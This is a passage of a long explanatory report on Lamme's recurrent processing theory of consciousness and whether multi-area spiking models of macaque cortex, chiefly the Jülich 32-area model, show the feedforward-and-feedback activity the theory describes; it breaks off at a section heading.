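# Multi-area spiking models of macaque and mouse cortex, recurrent processing theory, and what their builders might owe

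## Recurrent processing theory and five tests for a simulated cortex

Recurrent processing theory is a neuroscientific theory of conscious vision that Victor Lamme of the University of Amsterdam has developed since about 2000, largely from recordings in the visual cortex of monkeys. When an image falls on the eye, a wave of activity runs from the first visual region of the brain to higher ones in little more than a tenth of a second, and signals then travel back. The theory holds that the outgoing wave is unconscious, however much processing it does, and that conscious vision begins when the returning signals interact with activity in the early regions. According to the theory, a person or animal can consciously see an image without reporting it or paying attention to it.

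Several research groups have built computer models of macaque and mouse cortex that simulate individual neurons, and in some of them the simulated regions send signals both forward and back. The groups use these models to study how the wiring of the cortex shapes its activity. But Lamme's theory is about neurons and connections, so we can ask whether the activity it describes occurs in any of the models. If it does, we can also ask whether that tells us anything about experience or gives the builders any obligations.

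### Areas, spikes and loops

The cortex is the outer sheet of the brain. Anatomists divide it into areas, each with its own anatomy and connections. The primary visual cortex, V1, is the first of these areas to receive information from the eyes. Each V1 neuron responds to a small patch of the visual field, called its receptive field, and typically responds best to lines of one orientation there. The extrastriate areas lie beyond V1. They include the neighboring V2 and, much further along the visual pathway, the inferior temporal cortex, where some neurons respond selectively to faces. Mice also have a V1, surrounded by smaller visual areas. One of these, the lateromedial area (LM), comes up often.

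Neurons signal to one another with spikes, brief electrical pulses of roughly uniform size. In a spiking model each simulated neuron sends such pulses at particular moments, whereas a coarser kind of model tracks only average firing rates. The simplest neuron in common use is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It has no shape, only a voltage $V$, which drifts back towards a resting value whenever nothing arrives:

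$$\tau \frac{dV}{dt} = -(V - V_{\text{rest}})$$

The time constant $\tau$ sets how fast the neuron forgets. A spike from an excitatory neuron pushes $V$ up a little and a spike from an inhibitory neuron pushes it down. When $V$ reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a spike of its own and $V$ drops back to a reset value. (In many versions each incoming spike delivers a short current instead of an instant push, which smooths the sums without changing the idea.)

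The timing of a returning signal can matter as much as its strength. To use round numbers, suppose a neuron has a resting value of −65 millivolts, a threshold of −50, and a time constant of 10 milliseconds, and each excitatory spike raises its voltage by 1.5 millivolts. Earlier input has left it at −55 millivolts, 10 above rest. After 5 milliseconds with no input, that excess has been multiplied by $e^{-5/10}$, about 0.61, so the voltage is roughly −58.9. Six excitatory spikes then arrive together and add 9 millivolts, which brings the voltage to −49.9, just over the threshold, and the neuron fires. If the same six spikes had arrived another 5 milliseconds later, the excess would have decayed to 3.7 millivolts, the voltage would have peaked at about −52.3, and the neuron would not have fired.

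Some models use biophysically detailed neurons instead, which have a branching shape and simulated ion currents. These cost far more to compute.

Feedforward connections run from areas nearer the senses to higher areas, and feedback connections run the other way. Neurons within one area also excite and inhibit each other, partly through horizontal connections that run sideways through the cortical sheet, and this is called local recurrence. Feedback affects V1 responses even when the scene contains no objects. In *Top-down feedback controls spatial summation and response amplitude in primate visual cortex*, Nurminen, Merlin and colleagues (2018) reduced the feedback from V2 to V1 using optogenetics, a technique for controlling chosen nerve cells with light. The receptive fields of V1 neurons grew. The neurons responded less to stimuli inside the receptive field and more to stimuli that extended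 into its immediate surround. Feedback therefore controls how strongly a V1 neuron responds and how large an area it sums input over, so a change in V1 firing after feedback is lost could reflect only these effects.

The source of the feedback also matters in a simulation. If V1 drives a simulated higher area whose neurons send spikes back to V1, the two areas form a closed loop. A modeller can instead replace the higher area with a prepared stream of spikes sent into V1. Activity in V1 cannot change this supplied feedback. Other simulations, called resting-state runs, have no stimulus, only background input that keeps the neurons firing.

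### What Lamme claims

The theory's distinction between feedforward and recurrent processing comes from Lamme and Roelfsema's *The distinct modes of vision offered by feedforward and recurrent processing* (2000). They concluded from the time each area takes to begin responding to an image that activity reaches many visual areas very quickly, in what they called the feedforward sweep. Horizontal connections within areas and feedback from higher areas then keep changing the neurons' tuning. The sweep can group features for which the brain has fixed wiring, but it probably cannot produce awareness. They argued that in many cases recurrent processing has to follow before a stimulus can enter consciousness.

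Six years later, Lamme went further in *Towards a true neural stance on consciousness* (2006). Each level of the visual hierarchy takes only about 10 milliseconds, so after 100 to 150 milliseconds the image has affected the whole brain, which is already preparing possible movements. From their first spikes, neurons are selective for motion, depth, colour, shape and even faces. On Lamme's account, none of this amounts to seeing, and conscious experience seems to require that high-level and low-level visual areas interact.

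Lamme thought that by 2006 people increasingly accepted that recurrence is necessary for experience. Whether it is sufficient is much harder to settle, because recurrence sometimes occurs when the subject reports nothing. In one experiment that Lamme describes, people watched a stream of black and white letters and reported the white vowels, while textured squares sometimes appeared around the letters. Half of the participants said afterwards that they had not seen any squares, but their brain recordings showed recurrent interactions between visual areas. One can conclude that recurrence is not enough for experience or, as Lamme is inclined to, that these people saw the squares and kept no memory of them.

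Lamme's argument for the second reading starts from an undisputed case, in which people report what they see when recurrence includes both the visual areas and the frontoparietal network (regions at the front and side of the brain involved in attention and report). Stimuli that a mask has made invisible can still activate frontoparietal neurons, so activation there is not enough, and Lamme concludes that recurrence is the essential ingredient. But the masking result leaves open the possibility that recurrence must include the frontoparietal areas to produce experience. Lamme also appeals to learning. Recurrence makes the neurons on both sides of a synapse active at the same time, which is the classic condition for synapses to change, and this applies equally to spikes in the front and back of the brain. Lamme then proposes that "we could even define consciousness as recurrent processing",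 but does not claim to be certain that the definition is ultimately correct.

The safest reading is that loops within a single area are part of recurrent processing but not enough by themselves for consciousness. Both papers count horizontal connections, along with feedback, as part of recurrent processing, and the 2006 paper describes an exchange of information "between higher and lower areas, and within areas". In a later text, *Is it all about distance, or time?*, Lamme attributes the relevant signals to horizontal and feedback connections working with and against each other. But the 2006 paper describes what consciousness seems to need as an interaction between high-level and low-level areas. On this reading, a simulated V1 on its own, however dense its internal connections, would meet only part of the theory's requirements.

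Lamme also leaves open some questions that a modeller would want settled. Recurrence of "sufficient strength" would count as conscious, but Lamme gives no threshold. Recurrence always occurs with prolonged firing in high-level neurons, so perhaps the prolonged firing is what matters. To separate the two, Lamme suggests interrupting the feedback to V1 while recording from face-selective cells higher up. The theory also has many critics. In *A new low*, which defends a revised version, Kozuch concedes that the theory has lost popularity to theories that require higher-level processing, though these now face difficulties of their own.

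### Figure and ground in monkeys and people

Much of the evidence concerns one effect, figure-ground modulation. The usual display is a square patch of short line segments on a background of segments with the opposite orientation. An experimenter can swap the orientations and move the square so that the same segments fall inside a V1 neuron's receptive field, once as part of the square and once as part of the background. Any extra firing in the first case is the modulation, and it has to come from the rest of the scene.

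The signal that separates figure from background arrives late in V1. *Need for cross-level iterative re-entry in models of visual processing* describes recordings that Lamme and Roelfsema made in awake monkeys. About 40 milliseconds after the display appeared, V1 neurons responded according to the orientation of the lines. Some 40 milliseconds later, the same neurons had become sensitive to the boundaries of the square, and at roughly 120 milliseconds they distinguished the square from its background. Ablating the extrastriate cortex removed this last signal but left the responses to orientation and boundaries sharp. The contribution of higher areas therefore appears in the response to an object's surface, and a late response to its edges alone does not show that they are contributing. *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions* describes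 the extra activity as spreading through the interior of the square and filling it in. According to Lamme's later text, the information that distinguishes a neuron's patch of figure from a patch of background has to cross about 20 millimetres of cortex, a long way for a cell with a small receptive field.

In *Two distinct modes of sensory processing observed in monkey primary visual cortex*, Supèr, Spekreijse and Lamme (2001) compared trials on which monkeys detected a stimulus with trials on which they missed it. The component of V1 activity after 100 milliseconds was selectively suppressed on the misses. This is about as direct a link between late V1 activity and perception as animal recordings offer, but Lamme discusses a complication from the same work in the 2006 paper. When the experimenters increased the number of catch trials, the monkeys became more cautious about reporting a figure,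 and the late signal was present even on trials with no report. Lamme takes this to mean that the monkeys saw the figure but held back from reporting it. Someone who ties consciousness more closely to report would take it as recurrence without experience, and the recordings are consistent with both interpretations.

Anaesthesia and masking remove experience by less ambiguous means. Lamme, Zipser and Spekreijse reported in 1998 that figure-ground modulation disappeared from macaque V1 under anaesthesia, while the neurons kept their ordinary tuning. The early response can therefore survive without the late one. But an anaesthetic affects the brain in many ways at once, so the result cannot show that the animal stopped seeing because the modulation was missing. In backward masking, a second stimulus follows the first so closely that the first becomes hard or impossible to see. Lamme notes in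 a review of this work that stimuli which people or animals cannot detect still activate V1, the inferior temporal cortex and even motor cortex, for about as long as they are physically present. The mask interrupts the delayed activity, but it is itself a stimulus and acts on the whole visual system, so it is hard to tell whether perception fails because the first response was cut short or because the mask set off activity of its own.

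In people, a magnetic pulse over the back of the head about 100 milliseconds after a stimulus disrupts awareness of it. The effective pulse comes earlier for higher areas than for V1, which makes sense if the pulse interrupts a signal returning from higher areas, but not if it interrupts one on its way up. *On the Necessity of Recurrent Processing during Object Recognition* (2021), an experiment with 60 participants, suggests that recurrence matters more when an object must be separated from its surroundings, and that feedforward activity may suffice for an object in isolation. The size of figure-ground modulation in human cortex has still not been well measured. *Characterizing figure-ground response modulation in human visual cortex*, a brain-imaging study of 27 people, set out to measure it across V1, V2 and V3 because nobody had properly established how it varies with stimulus strength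 or between areas.

### Switching off mouse cortex at a chosen moment

Optogenetics avoids the problem with masks, because light can silence one area at any delay after the stimulus. Most of this work uses mice, so it depends on mice being able to see figures. *Figure-ground perception in the awake mouse and neuronal activity elicited by figure-ground stimuli in primary visual cortex* reports that they can detect and locate a figure that differs from its background only in orientation, across a fair range of sizes and positions. The hardest part of the training was moving from figures that also differed in brightness to figures that differed only in orientation, and the experimenters had to adapt their protocol to get most of the mice through it.

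In *The essential role of recurrent processing for figure-ground perception in mice*, Kirchberger, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) then silenced only the delayed phase of the V1 response, after V1 had had time to pass its first signals to the higher areas. According to the institute's account, published by Medical Xpress as *Feedback activity in the visual cortex is necessary for the perception of objects* (2021), the mice could still detect simple stimuli but not stimuli on a complex background.

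Taken alone, this experiment shows that late V1 activity is necessary for the task, but not that feedback is, because silencing V1 also stops the loops within V1 and its later output to higher areas. The surviving ability to detect simple stimuli is also less informative than it seems, since mice can do that to some extent without a working V1. The second part of the study tests feedback more directly. Neurons in the higher visual areas also fired more for figures than for backgrounds, and when Kirchberger and colleagues silenced those areas, the figure-ground modulation in V1 decreased, though they do not claim in their summary that it vanished. Some of what remained may come from horizontal connections, which would fit Lamme's inclusion of them in his theory.

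They also found that figures raised the activity of one class of inhibitory neuron in V1 (VIP cells) and suppressed another (somatostatin cells), with a net increase in the activity of pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons. Silencing the VIP cells weakened the modulation. The extra activity a figure evokes therefore comes partly from reduced inhibition, and a model with only one kind of inhibitory neuron could not reproduce this mechanism.

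Other mouse experiments support the general picture but complicate it. Feedback gives V1 neurons a second receptive field, so they can respond to stimuli outside their ordinary feedforward one. In *Cortico-cortical feedback engages active dendrites in visual cortex*, Fişek, Herrmann and colleagues (2023) mapped the influence of LM on V1 and found that feedback is relatively suppressive where the source and target represent the same place in the visual field, and relatively facilitating where they are offset. *A central and unified role of corticocortical feedback in parsing visual scenes* also reports separate facilitating and inhibitory signals, and finds feedback crucial for several kinds of figure-ground percept.

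In an especially clean experiment, whose abstract appears in Neuroscience News, mice saw drifting gratings that were partly an illusion created by brightness contrast. V1 neurons responded to the illusory gratings much as they did to real ones, but later. When the experimenters inhibited the higher visual areas, the response to the illusion fell but the response to real gratings did not. This is good evidence that feedback has a specific effect, because a general loss of excitation would have lowered both responses.

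*Mice and primates use distinct strategies for visual segmentation* gives a reason for care in extending these results to monkeys and people. The figures in its experiments moved in the opposite direction to the background. Humans, macaques and mouse lemurs picked them out easily whatever the texture. Mice were severely limited, and when the task forced them to locate such figures with natural textures, they memorised the textures. Recordings from V1, LM and a third visual area of the mouse matched the behaviour. A model of mouse cortex that failed with moving figures might therefore be accurate, so orientation-defined figures are a fairer test.

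### The five tests

These experiments suggest five things to look for in a simulation. The list is this report's own, and Lamme has not proposed one like it.

1. A stimulus to the early area reaches higher areas.
2. Activity returns to the early area through simulated feedback.
3. The late response of the early area shrinks in a removal test.
4. The late response carries information about the organisation of the scene, such as figure against ground.
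5. The late response weakens under conditions that abolish experience, such as masking or anaesthesia.

The first test corresponds to the feedforward sweep. Resting-state runs cannot meet it because they have no stimulus. Even with a stimulus, not every model with the right wiring will meet it. In a network of spiking neurons, a signal may die out after an area or two, or it may set off runaway firing unrelated to the input.

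The second test requires activity to complete a loop between early and higher areas. Activity caused by the stimulus must travel up, and the resulting activity in higher areas must travel back down, so feedback connections alone are not enough. A model whose feedback is supplied from outside this loop fails, however realistic the effect on V1, because its early and higher areas never interact.

For the third test, the late response is the early area's activity after the first feedforward wave. In the monkey recordings this begins at about 100 milliseconds, though it might begin sooner in a small model with short delays. A removal test runs the same stimulus twice, once with the feedback connections intact and once with them cut. This is similar to silencing the higher areas in an animal, but much cleaner, because a simulation can delete the connections and leave every neuron in place. Given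 what Nurminen and colleagues and Fişek and colleagues found, some neurons may fire more without feedback, so the test concerns the late response as a whole. Cutting excitatory connections lowers firing almost anywhere, so a drop in the late response is more informative if the early response stays the same.

A model could pass the first three tests with feedback that only amplifies responses, so the fourth is meant to detect this. It requires the design used in monkeys, or an equivalent, with the same local input placed once on a figure and once on the background. A flash or a full-field grating is unsuitable because neither contains a figure. A late response to boundaries is not quite enough either, because the boundary signal in monkeys survived the loss of extrastriate cortex.

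To apply the fifth test to a simulation, researchers reproduce an intervention that removes experience in an animal and check whether the model's late response disappears as the animal's does. The test does not assume that the model has any experience to lose. Masking is easy to reproduce by presenting a second stimulus soon after the first. Reproducing anaesthesia means altering the model's synapses or neurons as a drug would, so the result is only as reliable as the pharmacology. Crude interference weakens nearly everything, so the result to look for is the one seen in the monkeys, where ordinary tuning survives and the figure signal disappears.

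The list's main omission is synaptic change, even though Lamme closely connects learning with recurrence. A model with fixed synaptic strengths can have extensive recurrent activity and learn nothing from it. But the V1 experiments measured firing and behaviour, and they provide no plasticity result to compare with a model. The list also sets no threshold for how strong recurrence must be, because the theory does not provide one.

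A model may do badly on a test because someone ran the experiment and found that the late response did not shrink, or that it carried no information about the figure. It may also do badly if nobody has run the experiment, often because the model was built for a different purpose. Only a result from the experiment is evidence about the model, and a further simulation could supply one where it is missing.

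## The Jülich model of 32 macaque visual areas at rest

Researchers at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany built a spiking model of all the vision-related areas in one hemisphere of the macaque cortex. It has 4.13 million leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and about 24 billion synapses. Schmidt, Bakker and colleagues (2018) describe its behavior in *A multi-scale layer-resolved spiking network model of resting-state dynamics*. The model's areas form closed loops, as Lamme's theory requires, but the study simulated it only at rest, with only background input.

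### Building the patches

The 32 areas come from a widely used map of the macaque cortex by Felleman and Van Essen. They run from V1 and V2 at the back of the brain through the temporal and parietal lobes to two frontal areas, the frontal eye field and area 46. The model therefore includes part of the frontoparietal network, which some of Lamme's opponents think is necessary for experience.

Schmidt and colleagues kept the simulation manageable by modelling only the cortex beneath one square millimetre of each area's surface. Each patch had realistic numbers of neurons and of synapses per neuron. Most earlier models of this size had saved computing time by giving each neuron far fewer synapses, which changes how a network behaves. For example, the input to a neuron with 100 strong synapses fluctuates much more than the input to one with 10,000 weak synapses.

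Each area in the model has four cortical layers, numbered 2/3, 4, 5 and 6, except TH, which has no layer 4. Each layer contains one excitatory and one inhibitory population of neurons, making 254 populations in all. The patch of V1 has 197,936 neurons and the patch of TH, where neurons are less dense, has 73,251.

All of these neurons have the same electrical properties. Their resting voltage, threshold and time constant match those in the previous section's worked example, but a typical excitatory spike raises the voltage by only 0.15 millivolts. A neuron at rest therefore needs about 100 such spikes almost at once to fire. Inhibitory synapses are 11 times as strong. The model has only one kind of inhibitory neuron, so it cannot reproduce the interplay between VIP and somatostatin cells that Kirchberger and colleagues found in mice. Its synapses never change strength.

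The wiring between areas comes mostly from tracing experiments, in which anatomists inject a dye into one area and count the neurons elsewhere whose axons have taken it up. These data have many gaps, and Schmidt, Bakker and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-scale account of the network structure of macaque visual cortex*, explain the rules they used to fill them. They had counts of this kind for injections into only 11 of the 32 areas. The counts fall off exponentially with distance, so they estimated the missing ones from

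$$F = c\, e^{-\lambda d}$$

where $F$ is the fraction of dyed neurons that lie in a given area, $d$ is the distance to that area, and $c$ and $\lambda$ are constants fitted to the known cases. They also needed to know which layers each connection starts from. Good measurements covered about a quarter of the connected pairs, and for the others they used the ratio of neuron densities in the two areas, which correlates with the layers involved.

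For the wiring inside each patch, Schmidt and colleagues adapted Potjans and Diesmann's earlier model of a generic piece of cortex, whose data came mainly from the touch cortex of rats and the visual cortex of cats. The proportions of excitatory and inhibitory neurons also come from cats. The "macaque" model therefore combines data from three species, and they warn that individual entries in the connection table are only rough. The overall pattern looks more trustworthy, because when they grouped the areas by connection strength, the early visual areas, the frontal areas and the two main visual pathways mostly came out as anatomists would expect.

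About 35% of the input to each neuron comes from outside the simulated network, as random spikes with a constant average rate. These spikes replace input from the rest of the same area, the non-visual cortex and everything below the cortex, including the thalamus, which normally passes signals from the eyes to V1. The average neuron has about 9,500 synapses. If about 3,300 of these are external and each delivers 10 spikes a second, about 33 random spikes reach the neuron every millisecond.

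### How much cortex, and how long a signal takes

The real visual cortex has about 800 million neurons per hemisphere, so the model includes

$$\frac{4.13\text{ million}}{800\text{ million}} \approx 0.5\%$$

of them, or one neuron in 194. But the share differs greatly between areas, because every area gets one square millimetre whatever its real size. V1 has roughly 300 million neurons, of which the model includes one in 1,500. For TH, with about 3 million, it is one in 41. In a real macaque V1 has about 100 times as many neurons as TH, and in the model it has fewer than three times as many. The higher areas therefore have far more weight relative to V1 than they do in the animal, at least by number of neurons. Schmidt and colleagues note that a network of the full size would already fit on the largest supercomputers of 2018, and that approaching it would reduce such distortions.

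The modellers set the delay between two areas by dividing the distance by a conduction speed of 3.5 metres per second and adding some random scatter. *Full-density multi-scale account of structure and dynamics of macaque visual cortex* (Schmidt, Bakker and colleagues, 2015), an early version of the work, lists the distances in a table. V1 is 27.8 millimetres from the lateral intraparietal area, a parietal area involved in attention and eye movements, so a spike takes about 8 milliseconds to get there. Another area in the table is 62.9 millimetres from V1, which gives a delay of 18 milliseconds. The longest delay between any two areas is about 25 milliseconds, so even the longest round trip takes about 50.

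In the monkey recordings, the figure signal in V1 came about 80 milliseconds after the first response. In that time, a spike could travel from V1 to the lateral intraparietal area and back five times, so conduction between areas accounts for only a small part of the interval. The rest presumably comes from the time neurons take to integrate their inputs, and from activity that passes through several areas or repeatedly around the same loop. The model's delays would allow a late response in V1, including one that begins well before 100 milliseconds. The model leaves out the long horizontal connections across V1, which might matter for the timing. Within a patch, an excitatory spike takes 1.5 milliseconds on average to reach its target, wherever the target is.

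### Two stable states

Before looking at single neurons, it helps to know which overall levels of activity the network can sustain. Schmidt and colleagues worked this out with mean-field theory, which describes each population by its average firing rate. The average input to population $i$ is

$$\mu_i = \tau \sum_j K_{ij} J_{ij} \nu_j + \text{external input}$$

where $K_{ij}$ is the number of synapses that each of its neurons receives from population $j$, $J_{ij}$ is their strength, $\nu_j$ is the firing rate of population $j$, and $\tau$ is the time constant. This average and the size of the fluctuations around it determine how fast population $i$ fires. The network is in a steady state when the 254 rates that go into the equations are the same as the 254 that come out.

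A single hypothetical population shows how more than one such state can exist. Suppose its neurons fire at 2 spikes per second when their neighbours fire at 2, and at 100 when their neighbours fire at 100. Both rates sustain themselves. A third rate in between, say 30, also sustains itself, but it is unstable. At 31, the neurons excite each other a little too much and the rate climbs towards 100, while at 29 it sinks towards 2. Very close to 30, the rate changes slowly because input and output almost balance.

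The full network also has two stable states. In one, most populations fire irregularly at moderate rates, but the excitatory neurons in layers 5 and 6 are almost silent. In the other, nearly every population fires far too fast and in synchrony. The simulations settled into one of the two after about 100 milliseconds, whatever their starting conditions.

Neither state is much like a real cortex. More external input could make the silent deep layers fire, but even a small increase tipped the whole network into runaway firing. The group solved this with a method from *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome* (Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues, 2017), which uses the mean-field equations to find the connections that matter most for keeping the network out of the runaway state. The group then adjusted those connections within the uncertainty of the anatomical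 data, changing the number of synapses per neuron by 11.3% on average. After that they could raise the external input to the excitatory neurons by 12.5% in layer 5 and about 42% in layer 6, and both populations began to fire at reasonable rates.

This seems fair, because the anatomy only loosely constrains the wiring. Schuecker and colleagues describe such models as "necessarily underconstrained" even with the best available data. But it means the builders partly put the plausible firing rates into the model themselves, so the rates are weak evidence that the model is right.

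### The factor χ and the metastable state

The areas still hardly affected one another. When synapses between areas were as strong as those within them, the populations fired steadily, at average rates between 0.05 and 11 spikes per second, with only small fluctuations. This activity, which *Fast Simulation of a Multi-Area Spiking Network Model of Macaque Cortex* (2022) calls the ground state, does not look like recordings from resting monkeys.

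Nobody has comprehensive data on the strength of synapses between areas, so Schmidt and colleagues treated it as adjustable. They multiplied it by a factor χ for excitatory target neurons and by 2χ for inhibitory ones. The extra inhibition lets areas influence each other strongly without runaway firing. In experiments on mouse visual cortex, inputs from other areas produced larger currents in one class of inhibitory neuron than in pyramidal cells, which gives this choice some independent support.

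As χ increased from 1, the firing rates fluctuated more. From χ = 2 upwards, the network jumped to the runaway state at some point in the simulation. At χ = 1.9, it stayed in the low state for the whole 100 seconds but produced bursts at irregular intervals, in which whole populations fired together for up to several seconds. These bursts spread across the areas. The average firing rate was 14.6 spikes per second, a little above the spontaneous rate measured in V1 of alert monkeys. The real gap may be larger, because electrodes tend to miss neurons that rarely fire.

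The network at χ = 1.9 is metastable, meaning it can stay in its low state for a long time but a large enough fluctuation could push it out. According to the mean-field analysis, the low state remains stable to small disturbances as χ rises, but fewer and fewer starting points lead to it because the boundary with the runaway state moves closer. In the made-up example, this would be like the unstable rate falling from 30 towards 2. Random fluctuations then often carry the network near the boundary, where the forces on it almost cancel, so it lingers before falling back. This lingering produces the bursts, which last hundreds of times longer than most of the model's delays and time constants, so no single neuron or connection could set their length.

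Later work by the same group suggests that the bursts depend on the whole network. *Usage and Scaling of an Open-Source Spiking Multi-Area Model of Monkey Cortex* (van Albada, Pronold and colleagues, 2020) simulates V1 in three settings.

V1's activity had no structure over time when random spikes replaced the other 31 areas. Simulating ten areas and replacing the remaining 22 raised the activity slightly but gave it no structure. The slow bursts appeared in V1 only when all 32 areas ran together.

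This is the nearest thing to a removal test on the model. It shows that V1 does not generate the bursts on its own, and that a steady stream of random spikes cannot replace the input from other areas. But it does not show that V1 contributes anything to the loop, because V1's activity would look the same if the bursts arose entirely among the higher areas and spread down to it.

The results do not seem to depend on the software. *Fast Simulation* describes runs of the model on a second simulator, ten for each state with different random seeds. Their firing rates, irregularity and correlations closely matched those from the original program. This rules out some programming errors, but it doesn't test whether the model resembles a macaque's cortex.

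### Fits to recordings from anaesthetised monkeys

Schmidt and colleagues first compared the simulated V1 with a published 15-minute recording of 140 neurons in one macaque's V1, made without visual stimulation. They computed the power spectrum of each, which measures how strongly the total firing fluctuates at each frequency, and added up the squared differences between the logarithms of the two spectra. This sum was 44 at χ = 1.9, against 793 at χ = 1 and 2180 at χ = 2.5. The distribution of firing rates also matched well at χ = 1.9, whereas the model had too many nearly silent neurons at χ = 1 and too many fast-firing ones at χ = 2.5.

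These differences are large, but the two alternatives are easy to improve on. At χ = 1 the areas barely interact, and at χ = 2.5 the network is in the runaway state, so both spectra are nearly flat. The comparison is good evidence that V1 needs strong but not excessive input from other areas to fluctuate as it does in the recording, but it is little evidence for 1.9 over, say, 1.8. Even at 1.9 the model had too much power between 20 and 40 hertz.

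The second comparison used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect measure of activity. Six macaques each had ten five-minute scans at rest. For every pair of areas, the researchers calculated how closely the two areas' activity rose and fell together, both in the scans and in the model. The correlation between the two sets of values was 0.44. The anatomical connection strengths alone, with no simulation, gave 0.34, and a map that recorded only whether each connection exists gave 0.20. The dynamics therefore add something to the anatomy, though they add less when the model's output goes through a simulation of blood flow to make it more like an fMRI signal, which lowers the correlation to 0.38.

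Schmidt and colleagues argue that the model fits the data about as well as it could, because the monkeys differ so much from one another. The correlation between pairs of monkeys averaged only 0.31, while the correlation between the model and individual monkeys averaged 0.39.

That ceiling looks too low. Noise in each monkey's data weakens the correlation between two monkeys twice, but weakens the correlation between a monkey and a noiseless model only once. If every monkey showed the same underlying pattern plus independent noise, a perfect model would correlate with each of them at about $\sqrt{0.31}$, or 0.56. By that standard the model has captured a good part of the shared pattern, but not all. Its groupings of areas also differ from those in the scans, and it underestimates the interactions among ventral, frontal and parahippocampal areas.

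A more serious problem for our purposes is that all the monkeys, the one with electrodes in V1 and the six in the scanner, were lightly anaesthetised. Since figure-ground modulation disappears from V1 under anaesthesia, the model may match a state in which the activity most relevant to recurrent processing theory is weak or missing. Schmidt and colleagues discuss anaesthesia mainly as an influence on the fMRI signal, and cite work in rats and marmosets suggesting that low doses have only mild effects. They also mention recordings from a monkey sitting in the dark, in which more synchronised V1 activity seemed to accompany drowsiness.

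The published fits include no data from awake animals against which to compare the model's spectrum or pattern of correlations, so they don't establish that this is a model of an unconscious brain. Light anaesthesia may leave much of the resting activity unchanged, in which case the same model might fit awake monkeys equally well.

### Why activity runs from higher areas to V1

The bursts start in some areas before others. To work out the order, Schmidt and colleagues took each pair of areas and found the time shift at which their firing rates were most strongly related, then looked for the single ordering of all the areas that best fitted these shifts. Parietal and temporal areas came first, and the early visual areas came late. The frontal areas also came late, but for a different reason. Their activity tended to dip after activity in the early visual areas had peaked.

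Even the best ordering had 196 of the 496 pairs (about 40%) the wrong way round. When the researchers shuffled the time shifts and fitted an ordering again, they got about 230 wrong, with a standard deviation of 12. Chance is below half of 496 because the fitting procedure finds the best ordering even in shuffled data. The real result is nearly three standard deviations better than chance, so the order is unlikely to be an accident, but it has many exceptions. The count shows only that some order exists. The claim that activity runs mainly in the feedback direction depends on which areas come first.

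This direction is surprising at first, because feedforward connections make up a larger share of the neurons' inputs than feedback connections do. But the equation for the average input contains the product $K_{ij} J_{ij} \nu_j$, so a connection's influence depends on how fast the source neurons fire as well as on the number of synapses. Feedforward connections start mainly in the upper layers and feedback connections mainly in layers 5 and 6. In the model, excitatory neurons in layer 5 fire much faster than those in layer 2/3.

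Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron has 600 feedforward synapses from layer 2/3 cells firing at 2 spikes per second, and 400 feedback synapses from layer 5 cells firing at 10. It then receives 1,200 feedforward spikes and 4,000 feedback spikes per second, even though most of its synapses are feedforward. Layer 6 also sends many feedback connections, but its neurons fire too rarely to have much effect.

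The group checked this with Granger causality, a statistical method that tests whether the past activity of one population improves predictions of another. Only about 4% of the connections between areas had a detectable influence by this measure, compared with a third of those within areas. Where feedback had an influence, it came mostly from layer 5.

Firing in layer 5 cannot explain why the bursts begin in parietal areas. Mean-field analysis suggests that these areas are the least stable, so fluctuations there are less likely to die out. When the researchers analysed each area in isolation, its stability was not systematically related to its place in the order in which the bursts spread, so the instability must come from the wiring of the whole network.

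The layer 5 explanation warrants caution. Layer 5 neurons were nearly silent until the builders gave them extra external input and adjusted the wiring, and they fire quickly partly because they take such a large part in the bursts. The direction of flow may therefore depend on choices made to fix a different problem. It would be useful to know whether the direction stays the same when the deep layers are activated in other ways.

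Schmidt and colleagues compare the flow from parietal to occipital areas with findings from human brain recordings during visual imagery, and with slow waves that travel from the front to the back of the brain in sleeping people and mice. Neither involves seeing something in front of the eyes. The comparison also does little to show whether the flow is related to experience. People are conscious of what they imagine but often report no experience when woken from slow-wave sleep, so if activity runs from higher areas to V1 in both conditions, its direction alone does not distinguish them.

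### No stimulus, and nowhere to put a figure

The simulated V1 was shown no image, so it had no late response to measure, and the runs cannot meet even the first of the five tests. Signals do pass along the model's closed loops, but the bursts that reach V1 through them began spontaneously elsewhere.

Adding a stimulus would not be enough to test for figure-ground modulation, because the patches have no internal layout. Any two neurons from a given pair of populations have the same chance of being connected, however far apart they would be in a real cortex. Connections between areas also start and end anywhere in the patches. So no V1 neuron has a receptive field at a particular place, and nothing in the wiring makes one neuron respond more to vertical lines and another to horizontal ones. An experimenter could make some neurons fire more than others, but could not place a square in one part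 of the visual field and its background in another.

Even with a proper map of the visual field, the simulated V1 would also cover too little of it to hold a figure and much of its surroundings. A round patch of one square millimetre is about 1.1 millimetres across, while Lamme estimates that information about a figure has to cross some 20 millimetres of cortex.

Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They write that random connections within populations are "unlikely to suffice for the brain to perform its computations", and suggest adding patchy connections, more cell types and a more realistic spread of connections between areas. Van Albada and colleagues describe the model as a platform for further work, and the group has since used a similar approach for the human brain in *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* (Pronold, van Meegen and colleagues, 2024).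 The next step for the macaque model was to give V1 input. The original network failed this test, and its successor groups neurons into clusters.

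## The clustered macaque model and its response to a stimulus

Pronold, Morales-Gregorio and colleagues in the Jülich group stimulated the simulated V1 of the 2018 model in a January 2024 preprint, *Cortical multi-area model with joint excitatory-inhibitory clusters accounts for spiking statistics*. They began with the model in its metastable state, sent extra random spikes into V1 for 200 milliseconds once a second, and averaged the results over 100 trials. V2 showed no detectable response, even though most of its connections from other areas come from V1.

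The stimulus was a pulse of noise with no visual content. Its spikes arrived at 30 per second through the connections that normally carry background input at 10 per second. V1 responded very differently from trial to trial, presumably because some pulses arrived during a spontaneous burst and others between bursts.

The same runs showed that many neurons in the old model fired at unrealistic rates, which its reasonable average rate had hidden. Many neurons in one parietal area, MIP, fired about 300 times a second, and rates well above 100 were common in four other areas. In two parietal areas, 7a and DP, the excitatory neurons in layer 5 fired far too much while those in layer 6 were silent. This weakens the earlier finding that resting activity runs mainly from higher areas to V1, because it depended on fast firing in layer 5 and on bursts that began in parietal cortex.

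### Why signals fade or run away

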